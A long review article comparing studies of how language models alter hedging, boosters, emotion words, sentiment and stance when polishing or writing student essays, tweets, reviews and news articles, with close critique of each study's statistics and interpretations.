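Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after polishing, n is the number of essays, and r is the correlation between an essay's rates before and after. By convention, a change of about two standard errors or more is significant. The paper does not give r, but some changes would be significant even if r were zero. Gemini's cuts would then be 4.4 standard errors for hedges and 5.3 for boosters, GPT-4o's cut in boosters would be 2.4, and every model's cut in reader pronouns would be more than 5. A positive r, which is likely when one text is a rewrite of the other, would make these figures larger.

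DeepSeek's increase in hedges, however, would fall just short of significance even if r were 0.9, so it is weak evidence for Liu and Zhu's interpretation that the model adds caution. Whether Qwen's smaller cuts are significant depends on r.

Liu and Zhu also argue that the models erase differences between students from different regions, because the standard deviations shrank. But a standard deviation tends to shrink when the average does, and the paper gives no separate figures for the three regions. The hedges in essays polished by GPT-4o are better evidence that polishing makes essays more alike, because their average hardly changed but their standard deviation fell from 8.62 to 5.83. GPT-4o probably removed hedges from essays that had many and added them to essays that had few.

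The averages don't show how individual sentences changed. One student wrote "I am for" part-time work in some cases, and Qwen changed this to "I strongly advocate", although it used fewer boosters overall. It also changed the same student's "I feel it is not advisable" to "I do not generally advise". Liu and Zhu consider this a firmer statement, but "generally" is itself a hedge. Another student wrote "I hate them who smoke at the restaurant." GPT-4o's version called secondhand smoke "universally acknowledged as a severe health hazard", which expresses less emotion and more certainty.

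### What the prompt asked for

The models had instructions to make the essays meet "the standards of elite American/British academic discourse". Many style guides tell academic writers to avoid "you" and rhetorical questions, so the models were partly following instructions when they removed them. Liu and Zhu acknowledge this problem and recommend repeating the experiment with a neutral prompt.

The prompt explains the changes in hedging less well, because academic writers hedge often. All four models also had the same instructions, so the difference between Gemini and DeepSeek must come from the models, though none of the four is current.

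Sanosi (2026), in *AI and Metadiscourse*, ran a similar study with significance tests, on a corpus of 240 texts by learners of English that GPT-4o revised. The revised texts had significantly more attitude markers, such as "unfortunately" and "important", and fewer linking words. Hedges, boosters and the other features did not change significantly. This fits Liu and Zhu's finding that GPT-4o left hedges nearly unchanged. But a fall in reader pronouns as large as the one Liu and Zhu found would probably have been significant in Sanosi's study, so Liu and Zhu's request for elite academic prose may well have caused much of that fall.

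### Essays that ChatGPT wrote from scratch

The differences are larger when a model writes the whole essay. Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that ChatGPT (GPT-4) wrote on the same topics, including fox hunting, boxing and Britain's relationship with the EU. The student essays were of A-level standard, the level of exams British pupils take at about 18. The researchers searched for 140 markers and checked every match by hand to discard cases such as a "may" that gives permission.

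| Marker | Students: count | Students: per 1,000 words | ChatGPT: count | ChatGPT: per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 1,659 | 21.25 | 543 | 7.46 |
| Boosters | 771 | 9.88 | 222 | 3.05 |
| Attitude markers | 251 | 3.22 | 122 | 1.68 |
| References to self | 250 | 3.20 | 6 | 0.08 |

ChatGPT's essays had about a third as many hedges and about a third as many boosters as the students' essays. They had 2.4 hedges for every booster, and the students' had 2.2. Gemini's polishing also made both kinds of marker much rarer but kept a similar balance between them.

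Even the direction of that small difference depends on whether "think" and "believe" count as boosters or hedges. Jiang and Hyland count them as boosters. But "I think boxing is dangerous" can be more tentative than "Boxing is dangerous", so other researchers might count "think" as a hedge. The students used the two verbs 142 times and ChatGPT used them 6 times. If both verbs count as hedges, the students used 2.9 hedges for every booster and ChatGPT used 2.5.

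The word "would" accounts for more than half of the gap in hedges between the students and ChatGPT. The students used it 599 times and ChatGPT used it 18 times. Without it, the students hedged 1.9 times as often as ChatGPT, instead of 2.8 times. ChatGPT used "often" more than the students did, 125 times to 49.

The age of the essays may explain some of the difference in "would". One student looks forward to the completion of the Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994. Another wonders what would happen if Britain joined the single market. These students were speculating about the future, while ChatGPT wrote about the same subjects some three decades later and could describe what had happened.

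"Must" was the most common booster in both sets, with 84 uses by the students and 83 by ChatGPT. It can express certainty, as in "He must be at home", or duty, as in "Governments must act". *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) studied words of obligation in several sets of texts, including 150 essays by American school students and GPT-4o essays on the same prompts. Models used such words less often overall, but the gap was mainly in "should", "have to" and "had to". The study also found fewer words of obligation in personal advice from eleven models, including GPT-5. ChatGPT may therefore have used "must" more to state duties formally than to express certainty.

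The students used almost twice as many attitude markers as ChatGPT, but 99 of their 251 were the word "even", which doesn't always express a feeling. Words like "shocked", "amazing" and "hopefully" are better evidence of emotion, and they appear among the students' most frequent attitude markers but not among ChatGPT's. Almost a third of ChatGPT's attitude markers were the word "essential", which judges importance without showing much emotion.

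Jiang and Hyland attribute the differences to ChatGPT's reliance on predicting likely words, which they argue favors grammar and content over the nuances of social interaction. This explanation is incomplete, because most of the text ChatGPT learned from was written by people who hedged often, so a good predictor should hedge too. Jiang and Hyland did not test a base model, so they can't separate the effects of learning to predict text from those of post-training.

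The prompt probably contributed as well, because it gave ChatGPT the role of an expert in academic writing, which would discourage "I". But Jiang and Hyland note that even published research articles contain more markers of stance (hedges, boosters, attitude markers and references to self) than ChatGPT's essays, so imitation of experts can't explain the whole gap. The students used even more than the articles, perhaps because they were inexperienced. ChatGPT also had to write 16 essays on transport from a single prompt, which may have made them more alike than 16 separate answers would be.

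*Rhetorical Distinctions* (2025), by the same two researchers, also found fewer hedges, boosters and attitude markers in ChatGPT's essays than in those of British students. An older and more independent study, by Herbold and colleagues in 2023, similarly found that human writing had more words expressing uncertainty or commitment, such as "might" and "must", according to *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026).

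### Politeness and addressing the reader

Liu and Zhu interpret the loss of "we", "you" and rhetorical questions using the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory. In this theory, people want others to approve of them and not to impose on them. Arguing can threaten both wishes, because the writer tells readers they are wrong and asks them to change their minds. A student who asks "Should smoking be banned at all the restaurants?" invites the reader to consider the question before hearing the answer, and "we" suggests that writer and reader are on the same side. Liu and Zhu see the pronouns and questions as deliberate choices that reflect the students' culture, and object to models treating them as errors.

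But British students make the same choices. *Does ChatGPT Write Like a Student?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2024) reports that in the same 290 essays, the students used 16.99 markers of reader engagement per 1,000 words and ChatGPT used 5.40. The students asked 134 questions and made 91 personal asides, such as "(hopefully in the near future)". ChatGPT asked 6 questions and made no asides. The paper gives conflicting totals for the students' reader pronouns, 499 and 799, but both are far above ChatGPT's 160. Models thus seem to avoid a habit that is common among students generally.

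This habit may still be stronger in learners than in native speakers. *Cohesion-First Rhetorical Architectures* (2025) compared Turkish learners of English with native-speaking students and found that the learners used more engagement markers (1.08 per 1,000 words against 0.33) and fewer hedges (0.92 against 1.69). If Chinese learners are similar, a model that made their essays more like those of native speakers would remove reader pronouns and add hedges, but Gemini removed both.

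The native-speaker essays in the Turkish study came from the same collection as Jiang and Hyland's student essays, yet one study found 1.69 hedges per 1,000 words and the other found 21.25, more than 12 times as many. The studies used different selections from the collection, but most of a gap this large must come from differences in what they counted as a hedge, so it makes sense to compare rates only within a study.

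### Studies that found more hedging

Bagni (2026), in *A Corpus-Based Comparison of Interactional Patterns in EFL Student and LLM-Generated Essays*, got a partly opposite result. He compared 58 exam essays by Italian university students with 12 essays by ChatGPT and DeepSeek-V3, whose prompts gave only the type of essay, the title and a length of about 200 words. Overall, the models hedged more than the students, but the direction depended on the type of essay:

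| Essay type | Students: hedges per 1,000 words | Models: hedges per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Compare and contrast | 2.40 | 11.17 |
| Argument | 11.36 | 5.93 |
| Discussion of both sides | 8.15 | 14.94 |
| All | 7.30 | 10.83 |

The models hedged less than the students only when the task was to argue for a view, as it was in Jiang and Hyland's study. The samples are very small, with only five hedges in the models' four argument essays. But the pattern is plausible, because a writer weighing two sides has more reason to write "may" than one trying to persuade.

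Results for boosters were more consistent than those for hedges. Bagni found 1.87 boosters per 1,000 words in the models' essays and 5.81 in the students'. All the models that Liu and Zhu tested also used fewer boosters than the students, as did ChatGPT in the British comparison. For student essays, the claim that models use fewer boosters is therefore safer than the claim that they hedge less.

Results for reviews are also mixed. Hart and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yao and Liu in which ChatGPT hedged less than human authors in academic book reviews. *A comparative study of pragmatic performance* compared 40 online reviews by ChatGPT with 40 by Chinese learners of English, and found that ChatGPT handled hedges and understatement better in negative reviews. Softening criticism in a second language is hard, so the learners may have wanted to hedge more than they could.

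*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes hesitancy that a writer only performs from hesitancy the writer has good reason for. Markers of performed hesitancy were about twice as frequent in model-written texts as in human ones, and experts and non-experts used them at almost the same rate. A model can therefore hedge more than people do without being more careful about its evidence.

### Newer models and the wording of the request

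In the most recent study, *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT's release. They used another model to count qualifications that the text given to the models didn't support, such as a new doubt about whether the results prove the claim. In a test with planted sentences, the counting model caught 97% of the unsupported qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other sentences.

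When prompted only to polish, no model added unsupported qualifications, even when told that the paper was going to a leading conference. When prompted for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra, the newest GPT model, wrote 1.30 unsupported qualifications per 100 words in paragraphs analyzing results, compared with 0.04 in the authors' originals. Across all the paragraphs, it softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%, and GPT-4o softened 15% and retracted 0.2%.

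Even when the researchers asked only for a scientifically accurate paragraph, without mentioning reviewers, GPT-6-astra added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as it did for peer review. Asking it to address the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise had the largest effect of any single request.

These results show that the same model can barely change an author's claims or weaken many of them, depending on a sentence in the prompt. The main measure counts only added qualifications and would miss a deleted "may", so the results do not show that polishing preserves certainty.

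Liao and colleagues also checked whether the added caution was justified. Two doctoral students read the full papers and judged 60 of the added qualifications. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. Retractions were warranted more often. Of the 18 changes that both students called retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and 1 was unnecessary.

Four other doctoral students read paragraphs that GPT-6-astra had either polished or revised to address reviewers' concerns. They found the revised paragraphs harder to read and thought their authors seemed less certain, with an average rating of 3.38 out of 5, compared with 4.35 for the polished ones. Two models acting as reviewers preferred the revised versions. When the researchers asked another model to delete only the added qualifications, these reviewers' overall scores fell by 0.82 points out of 10, although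 some of that drop may reflect other content lost in the trimming.

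## Opinion essays edited by three models: more emotion words, more neutral conclusions

Counts of hedges and boosters suggest how firmly an essay argues, but not which side it takes or how much feeling it contains. Abdulhai and colleagues studied both in two experiments, one with edited essays about self-driving cars and one with new essays about money and happiness. The edited essays contained more emotion words than the originals, which contradicts the idea that models simply express less emotion. In the money experiment, people who relied heavily on a model were more likely to take no side.

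### Five instructions, with and without an expert's comments

The essays about self-driving cars are the 86 that students wrote and revised in 2021. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model edited the first drafts under five different instructions:

| Edit | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count |
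| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Finish the essay, given only its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Expand on the ideas with more detail and depth |

The name "minimal" is misleading because the instruction asks for a rewrite and limits only the length, and the models treated it as a request to rewrite. To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used a program that turns each essay into a point, with similar essays close together, and measured how far each kind of edit moved it. The minimal edits by Gemini and GPT-5-mini moved the essays roughly five to nine times as far as the grammar edits did.

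The models made each edit both with and without an expert's comments on the student's draft. Including the comments makes the comparison with the students fairer, since the students had read them before revising. But when a model is asked to fix only the grammar, comments on the essay's argument give it a reason to change more. Measured with another program of the same kind, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5-mini moved the essays about three times as far with the comments as without them. This weakens the finding that models change an essay's meaning even when asked only to fix its grammar.

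### More positive words and more negative ones

The researchers counted emotion words with the NRC Emotion Lexicon. In the general edits, the density of positive words rose by 37% to 54%, negative words by 24% to 38%, and words linked to trust by 17% to 53%. The students' own revisions mostly changed each category by less than 5%. The models made larger changes when they did not have the expert's comments.

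These are densities, which can rise just because a text gets shorter. That probably didn't happen here, since the three general edits by GPT-5-mini that the researchers published are all longer than the drafts.

Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the result as a tendency to present arguments more optimistically, and suggest that training for human approval may favor text that most people find convincing. The larger rise in positive words fits a shift toward optimism, but the rise in negative words does not.

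Grammar may explain part of the increase in emotion words. The general edits also had 57% to 90% more adjectives, 40% to 60% fewer pronouns, and fewer words like "the". Adjectives are often on emotion lists, while "it" and "the" are not. Suppose a 100-word paragraph has 50 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and a fifth of them, or 10 words, are on an emotion list. If a rewrite of the same length has 65 such words and a fifth are still on the list, the count rises by 30%, to 13, without any greater preference for emotional vocabulary. This would affect positive and negative words alike. The researchers could test this by dividing the number of emotion words by the number of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs instead of by the number of all words.

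Models also add opposing arguments, which can introduce emotion words that don't describe the writer's own feelings. One student's essay in favor of self-driving cars conceded only that the technology was expensive and unfinished. GPT-5-mini's general edit added a paragraph about opponents, in which people "worry about privacy" and workers "fear job losses".

The reverse happened in an essay that begins with a car accident involving a roommate's friends. The student wrote that there is "something very calming and enjoyable about driving". The general edit removed this feeling. The minimal edit kept a version of it but also added "That accident has haunted me", which the student never wrote. An emotion-word count can't distinguish between the writer's own feelings, feelings attributed to other people and feelings the model made up.

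### Fewer pronouns and a more formal style

The minimal edits also cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, partly by replacing personal experience with general statements. One student wrote "I really question how feasible it is" to bring self-driving cars into everyday life. GPT-5-mini's expansion kept the pronoun but turned the doubt into a thesis: "I contend that broad adoption" is premature. Gemini's expansion of the same essay dropped the pronoun and began its thesis with "This essay argues".

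The edited essays also scored higher on LIWC's measure of analytic thinking. LIWC calculates this score from common grammatical words, and a text with fewer pronouns scores higher, so the increase partly repeats the finding about pronouns. It reflects a more formal style and doesn't measure whether the arguments improved.

Abdulhai and colleagues did not report scores for LIWC's tentative and certain categories, so their experiment can't show whether the edited essays hedged more or less on average. The published essays show how hedging changed in individual cases.

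### One student's verdict in several versions

In one of the published essays, a student argues that self-driving cars are dangerous, expensive and easy to hack, and writes that tests in several states are "proving that the hassle creates more danger than the convenience is worth". The student left this sentence unchanged in their own revision. GPT-5-mini's grammar edit changed it to say that the tests "suggest the hassle may create more danger", though no grammatical error required this. Replacing "proving" with "suggest" and adding "may" is certainty deflation, the opposite of what usually happened to radiology reports.

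The essay's verdict changed too:

| Version | Verdict on self-driving cars |
|---|---|
| Student's draft | They "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" |
| Student's own revision | The same words |
| Grammar edit | In the near term, they are "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help" |
| Minimal edit | They "present serious trade-offs" |
| General edit | Their risks "outweigh the advantages" |
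| Expansion | Widespread adoption is "premature and potentially harmful" |

Every version still opposes a rapid switch to self-driving cars, so the position hardly changed, although the minimal edit comes closest to neutral. The certainty changed most. The student predicted that the cars would do more harm than good, with no time limit. The grammar edit limits this prediction to the near term and adds a concession that "cautious, well-regulated testing" should continue.

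But in the opening paragraph, the grammar edit also added a flat statement that the risks and costs of self-driving cars "outweigh the benefits". The edit made the opening firmer and the conclusion more tentative, and a total for the whole essay could hide both changes.

In the essay about the accident, GPT-5-mini's general edit took the opposite position from the student's own revision. The student's draft lists advantages and disadvantages of self-driving cars and ends with the student wary and unwilling to buy one. When revising it, the student added a thesis against them: "we should not popularize self-driven cars into our society". GPT-5-mini's edit also ends with a clear thesis, but one that begins "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology", though the edit keeps the student's refusal to buy a self-driving car.

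Models can also change the certainty of the same essay in opposite directions. A student who strongly favored self-driving cars wrote that one "will probably be electric". Claude Haiku, expanding the essay, wrote that the switch to self-driving cars "will almost certainly coincide" with a switch to electric ones. The student also wrote that accidents caused by speeding, running red lights and other bad driving "will be eliminated". Claude described such behavior as "impossible" once people no longer drive, while GPT-5-mini wrote only that self-driving cars "can reduce" these accidents.

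Abdulhai and colleagues report that models tend to move the essays towards support for self-driving cars. They based this conclusion on reading examples rather than counting positions, and the published essays are only partial evidence for it. Three of the six essay writers were skeptical, and only the essay about the accident changed to a supportive position. The other two still opposed rapid adoption in every published version. The researchers chose the six essays to illustrate different kinds of writing, so this sample can't show how often positions change.

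### Essays about money and happiness

In the other experiment, 100 native English speakers in the United States each wrote an essay answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave 55 of them access to a model. The other 45 wrote without one.

Many of those with access to the model barely used it, so the researchers split the group into heavy users, who had the model produce much of the essay, and people who ignored it or used it only for information and advice. Judging from the reported statistics, there were about 26 heavy users.

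Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or staying neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than among people without access (p = 0.017). This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the essays written without a model were neutral, for example, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be.

The heavy users' essays also had about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion than on personal experience. Heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote without a model, but rated them less creative and much less in their own voice. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, a conference version of the paper based on 50 users, found the same loss of creativity and voice.

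### A neutral position in confident words

Some of the published neutral essays sound very certain. One heavy user's essay calls it "undeniable" that people need money for food, shelter and healthcare, and states that money alone "cannot unlock the deeper, intrinsic sources of joy". The essay takes neither side, but it doesn't hedge either statement.

By contrast, one person who wrote without a model took a side cautiously: "I believe, though, that money can lead to happiness for some people." This sentence has three softeners ("I believe", "can" and "for some people"), but the essay still argues that money can bring happiness. Another took the opposite side with no caution: "Money has never and will never lead to happiness."

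Counting hedges would therefore make the heavy user's essay look more certain than the essay with "for some people", even though only the latter takes a side.

Cautious wording is also harder for the judge, GPT-4o, to classify. "Money can lead to happiness for some people" could count as supporting the claim or as neutral. If GPT-4o classifies such statements differently from human readers, the 68.9% figure could be too high or too low, so a check against human ratings would be useful.

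A model's advice can change an essay's wording without changing its position. One participant wrote in a draft that "you can clearly see that money is not a necessity for happiness" and asked the model how to improve the draft. The model suggested opening this passage with "True happiness often stems from relationships and experiences", which dropped the booster "clearly" and added the hedge "often". The participant used much of this wording and wrote in the final essay that money is "not strictly necessary" for happiness.

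### Did the model cause the neutral essays?

The researchers controlled who had access to a model but not how much each person used it, which weakens the evidence that heavy use causes neutral essays. People with no opinion about money may be more willing than people with strong opinions to leave the essay to a model, and they might have written neutral essays anyway.

In one published conversation that fits this explanation, the participant asked the model for ideas, and it listed ten angles, including the limits of wealth and the benefits of financial security. The participant then asked for an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The request already contained the essay's neutral position. The model's list may have encouraged that position, but the model did not impose it on someone who wanted to argue for one side.

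Another problem is that the researchers used the final essays to group participants, along with participants' conversations with the model and their own estimates of how much they used it. The researchers formed the groups before analyzing the results, so they could not adjust them to improve the results. But if a balanced, impersonal essay made someone look more like a heavy user, the groups depended partly on the outcome being measured.

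A cleaner test would compare all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not, because nobody chose their group. However, the light users would dilute any effect. If 40% of the essays by light users and by people without access were neutral, compared with 68% of those by heavy users, about 53% of all essays by people with access would be neutral. With only 100 participants, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 40% and 53% about one time in five. The experiment is probably too small for this test, so it is plausible but not established that heavy use makes essays more neutral.

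Abdulhai and colleagues reported emotion words only for the essays about self-driving cars and counted positions only in the essays about money, so neither experiment shows whether neutral positions and extra emotion words occur in the same essays.

### Sentiment in the same essays

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) measured whether texts became more positive or negative overall, which an increase in emotion words does not show. They used all three drafts of the same 86 essays about self-driving cars, together with 402 other student essays and 89 very short arguments in English and German. Their main results come from four open models prompted to improve each argument. The largest was a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training).

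For the English texts, a program scored sentiment from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Huber and Niklaus conclude that the models made the English texts more negative. But their detailed results for Llama 3.1 are mixed:

| English texts | Original sentiment | Average change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars, first draft | 0.11 | −10.5 |
| Self-driving cars, second draft | 0.11 | +0.5 |
| Self-driving cars, third draft | 0.11 | +40.9 |
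| Other student essays | 0.16 | −1,157.8 |
| Very short arguments | 0.08 | −35.8 |

Sentiment rose in two of the five sets, though only slightly in one. The enormous fall in the other student essays comes from a single text whose original score was almost zero. A percentage change divides by the original score, so a text that starts near zero can produce a huge number. If one text goes from 0.01 to 0.11 and another from 0.30 to 0.20, the average score stays the same, but the percentage changes are +1,000% and −33%, which average +483%.

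Even the sign of the average is unreliable. The figures in the table imply an average of about −622% across all 749 English texts, but Huber and Niklaus also report an average of +629%. The same text probably explains both. If its original score was slightly below zero, dividing the change by that score gives a large negative percentage, while dividing by the score's absolute value gives a large positive one.

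Other figures from the same analysis are easier to trust. Sentiment fell by more than 20% in 335 of the texts, rose by more than 20% in 211 and changed less in the remaining 203. The average score fell from 0.132 to 0.114, a very small drop on a scale from −1 to +1. Llama 3.1 therefore lowered sentiment more often than it raised it, but the essays were still mildly positive on average.

Huber and Niklaus report a strong shift towards positive sentiment in the German set, but their averages for Llama 3.1 don't show that the texts became more positive. A different program scored these texts, giving each one a probability of being positive, neutral or negative. For Llama 3.1, the positive probability rose by an average of 162%, the neutral by 147% and the negative by 107%. The three must add up to 1 for each text, so they can't all rise in the same text. They can all rise on average only because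 large percentage increases from tiny starting values outweigh the decreases.

The German set also contains the same short arguments as the English set. The results may differ because of the language, but the difference between the two scoring programs is an equally good explanation.

The small change in sentiment is compatible with the large increase in emotion words because positive and negative words both increased. Suppose an essay has 6 positive and 3 negative words per 100. If positive words rise by 45% and negative words by 31%, which are typical figures for the general edits, the essay will have 8.7 and 3.9 per 100. The ratio of positive to negative words rises only from 2.0 to 2.2, so a program that scores the overall balance would detect little change.

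The two studies differ more on meaning. Huber and Niklaus read ten of Llama 3.1's rewrites from each set and found that the model mostly refined the existing text without significantly changing its meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues found large changes in meaning in essays from the same collection. The studies used different models and prompts, and Llama 3.1 had three examples of human revisions to imitate, which may have kept its rewrites closer to the originals.

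Huber and Niklaus also call the rewritten texts more "neutral", but they mean that the sentiment score is closer to zero, not that the texts take no side.

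## Tweets, product reviews and news: when emotional tone falls and when it rises

The student essays about self-driving cars were only mildly positive, so their sentiment could not fall far before reaching neutral. Tweets and product reviews often express fury or delight, and rephrasing by a model moves them closer to neutral. News articles written by models, by contrast, contain many more emotional words than those written by people.

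### Rephrased tweets and reviews

In *Echoes of authenticity*, a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study, Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal had language models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change, then compared the sentiment of the originals with that of the rephrased versions. Strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both moved towards neutral, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*. The shift appeared with every prompt and model the researchers tried, and also in Amazon product reviews.

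Telling the models to preserve the original sentiment did not prevent the shift, but the researchers had some success in reducing it by training a model further. The failed prompt can't establish ScienceBlog's claim that the effect is inherent in how these models work.

In an earlier version of the study, which used GPT-4, negative tweets moved further than positive ones, according to Warwick Business School's *How generative AI distorts human sentiment*. The average can therefore become more positive while individual tweets become more neutral. For example, if two tweets score −0.6 and +0.6 and their rewrites score −0.3 and +0.5, both are milder, but their average has risen from 0 to +0.1.

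The scores in that version came from VADER, a program that adds up ratings of the emotional words in a text. It converts the total, s, to a score between −1 and +1:

score = s ÷ √(s² + 15)

VADER rates "hate" at −2.7, so "I hate this." scores −2.7 ÷ √(7.29 + 15) = −0.57. It gives extra weight to capitals and exclamation marks, so "I HATE this!!!" scores −0.74. A model that only tidied the capitals and punctuation would move this tweet towards neutral. Most readers would probably find the tidied version calmer too, so the shift is not simply an error, but it could come from ordinary copy-editing rather than from avoiding emotional language.

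Neither ScienceBlog nor Warwick Business School gives the average size of the shift. The shift was statistically significant, but with 50,000 tweets even a tiny one would be.

### How a small shift can change a finding

Researchers study public opinion by measuring the sentiment of posts, assuming that posts show how their writers feel. When Wang and colleagues repeated earlier research on attitudes to climate change with rephrased tweets in place of the originals, they got notably different results.

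If every post lost the same proportion of its sentiment, many conclusions would survive, because the angrier of two groups would still look angrier. The problem is worse when only some people use a model and their number changes over time. Suppose the average score of tweets about a climate policy falls from −0.20 in one year to −0.25 in the next. In the second year, 40% of the authors use a model that halves the score of whatever they write. The measured average is then

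0.6 × (−0.25) + 0.4 × (−0.125) = −0.20

A study can find no change in opinion even when opinion has become more negative. The same can happen when researchers compare two groups, if one uses language models more than the other.

Counting posts as positive, negative or neutral can make a small shift look large. Researchers using VADER usually call a score neutral if it is between −0.05 and +0.05, so a drop from 0.06 to 0.04 turns a positive tweet into a neutral one. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding*, which used Australian public health data from the COVID-19 pandemic, found that tools frequently misclassified neutral texts and could not detect sarcasm. If a model rephrases "Great, another flood" as "There has been another flood", a program that scored the original as positive will record a loss of positive sentiment, although the author was never pleased.

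Researchers sometimes use models to rephrase text before analyzing it. *Identifying Public Response Topics* used three models to rewrite public replies to tweets from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in a style resembling the agency's. The aim was to sort short, messy replies by topic, which a more uniform style may make easier. The original replies would be the better source for anyone studying how angry they were.

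### Recovering the original sentiment

Wang and colleagues tested two remedies. One is to estimate the original sentiment from the rewrite. Researchers can have a language model rephrase tweets whose sentiment scores they already know, then fit a statistical model that predicts the old score from the new one. If rephrasing halved every score, for example, the correction would double the new score. ScienceBlog reports that these predictions recovered the original tone, but doesn't give an error rate.

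This correction is likely to work better for averages than for individual posts. If tweets that scored −0.9 and −0.5 both score −0.2 after a model rephrases them, the best guess for each original score is about −0.7, which matches their average but is off by 0.2 for each tweet. Researchers also need to know which posts a model has rephrased, because doubling the score of an untouched tweet would exaggerate its author's feelings.

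The other remedy is to fine-tune the rewriting model to preserve the emotional tone of the original text. Nobody then has to work out which posts went through a model. ScienceBlog calls the results promising but again gives no figure. Fine-tuning helps only if people use the fine-tuned model, which depends on the companies that make writing tools rather than on the researchers who study the posts.

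### News articles written from a short description

*A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* (Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro, 2026) compares about 200 Portuguese news articles, half factual and half false, with articles on the same stories by GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers reduced each human article to a short description of the story, its purpose and any source it cited, then prompted each model to write a news item from only that description.

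They counted words with a Portuguese version of LIWC. The table shows the percentage difference in word density between the models' articles and the human articles. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Category | Factual: GPT-4o | Factual: Mistral | Factual: Llama | False: GPT-4o | False: Mistral | False: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All affective words | +96* | +100* | +111* | +42* | +54* | +67* |
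| Positive emotion | +114* | +119* | +133* | +70* | +77* | +79* |
| Negative emotion | +40 | +20 | +44 | +5 | +9 | +22 |
| Anger | −15* | −23* | −19 | −33* | −51* | −40* |
| Sadness | −31* | −23 | −39* | −18* | −17* | +37 |
| Anxiety | +57 | +5 | +20 | −46* | −44* | −39* |
| Informal words | −54* | −56* | −72* | −64* | −54* | −64* |
| Tentative words | +60 | +47 | +73* | −14* | +12 | +27 |
| Certain words | +152* | +143* | +111* | +21 | +39 | +24 |

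In factual news, the models used about twice as many affective words as the human writers, and most of the increase came from positive words. Words for anger became rarer in all six comparisons and words for sadness in five. Negative words as a whole became slightly more common, but the increase was not significant. LIWC's negative category also includes general words that don't belong to a specific emotion such as anger or sadness. Rodrigues and colleagues' conclusion that the models consistently reduced negative emotions is therefore true only of some negative emotions.

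One pair of articles shows where the extra affective words can come from. The human-written article opens with a warning from the World Health Organization that diseases such as cancer and diabetes now kill more people than infectious diseases, then lists what the organization has published and the risk factors covered. GPT-4o's version calls the report "revealing", describes the diseases as a "monumental challenge" for health systems, and adds, "This significant change underscores the urgent need for public health strategies". These phrases comment on the importance of the news rather than express anyone's joy or fear.

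The experiment encouraged this kind of commentary because journalists had names, dates and figures to report, while the models had to turn a short description into a whole article. A separate analysis of vocabulary supports this explanation. Words typical of the human-written factual news included "November", "stated" and "President of the Republic", while the models' articles typically used phrases such as "it's crucial" and "to ensure". The comparison would be fairer if the models were given the journalists' notes.

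The researchers also varied the settings that control how randomly a model chooses words and found no notable change in the patterns, so the extra affective words are unlikely to result from one unusual setting.

### Certain and tentative words in the same articles

The models' factual articles had more than twice as many words from LIWC's certain category, such as "always". They also had more tentative words, such as "maybe", although only Llama's increase was significant. "May" was among the words most typical of GPT-4o's factual news. By contrast, ChatGPT's essays had fewer hedges and boosters than the British students' essays.

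Words classed as expressing certainty increased more than tentative ones, so the models' factual articles probably sound surer overall. This evidence is indirect because "always", for example, can describe how often something happens rather than how sure the writer is.

Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that models were more assertive and showed less doubt than people in false news. The table supports this for GPT-4o, which used 14% fewer tentative words. Mistral and Llama used slightly more, but neither difference was significant. GPT-4o and Mistral also used significantly fewer words like "should", which LIWC counts as marking a gap between how things are and how they ought to be.

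The larger percentages in the table are not always the more reliable ones. A 14% decrease is significant, but GPT-4o's 60% increase in tentative words in factual news is not. The statistical test compares each model article with its human counterpart and ranks the differences by size. A few articles full of "maybe" and "perhaps" can therefore raise the average a lot without making the increase significant, while a small decrease that appears in most articles can be significant.

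### An earlier study with base models

The models in the Portuguese study were all assistants, and Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that training these models to avoid upsetting content reduced anger and sadness. An older study casts doubt on whether this is the whole explanation. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024) used six base models, which had no such training. The researchers collected 13,371 *New York Times* articles published after the models' release and had each model continue from each article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph.

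A classifier then assigned one emotion, or none, to each paragraph:

| Label | Human paragraphs (%) | Six base models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.2 | 53.7–56.6 |
| Joy | 8.3 | 8.5–9.8 |
| Disgust | 9.4 | 7.2–8.3 |
| Fear | 10.8 | 8.3–9.3 |
| Anger | 8.0 | 6.1–7.7 |
| Sadness | 8.5 | 8.8–9.7 |

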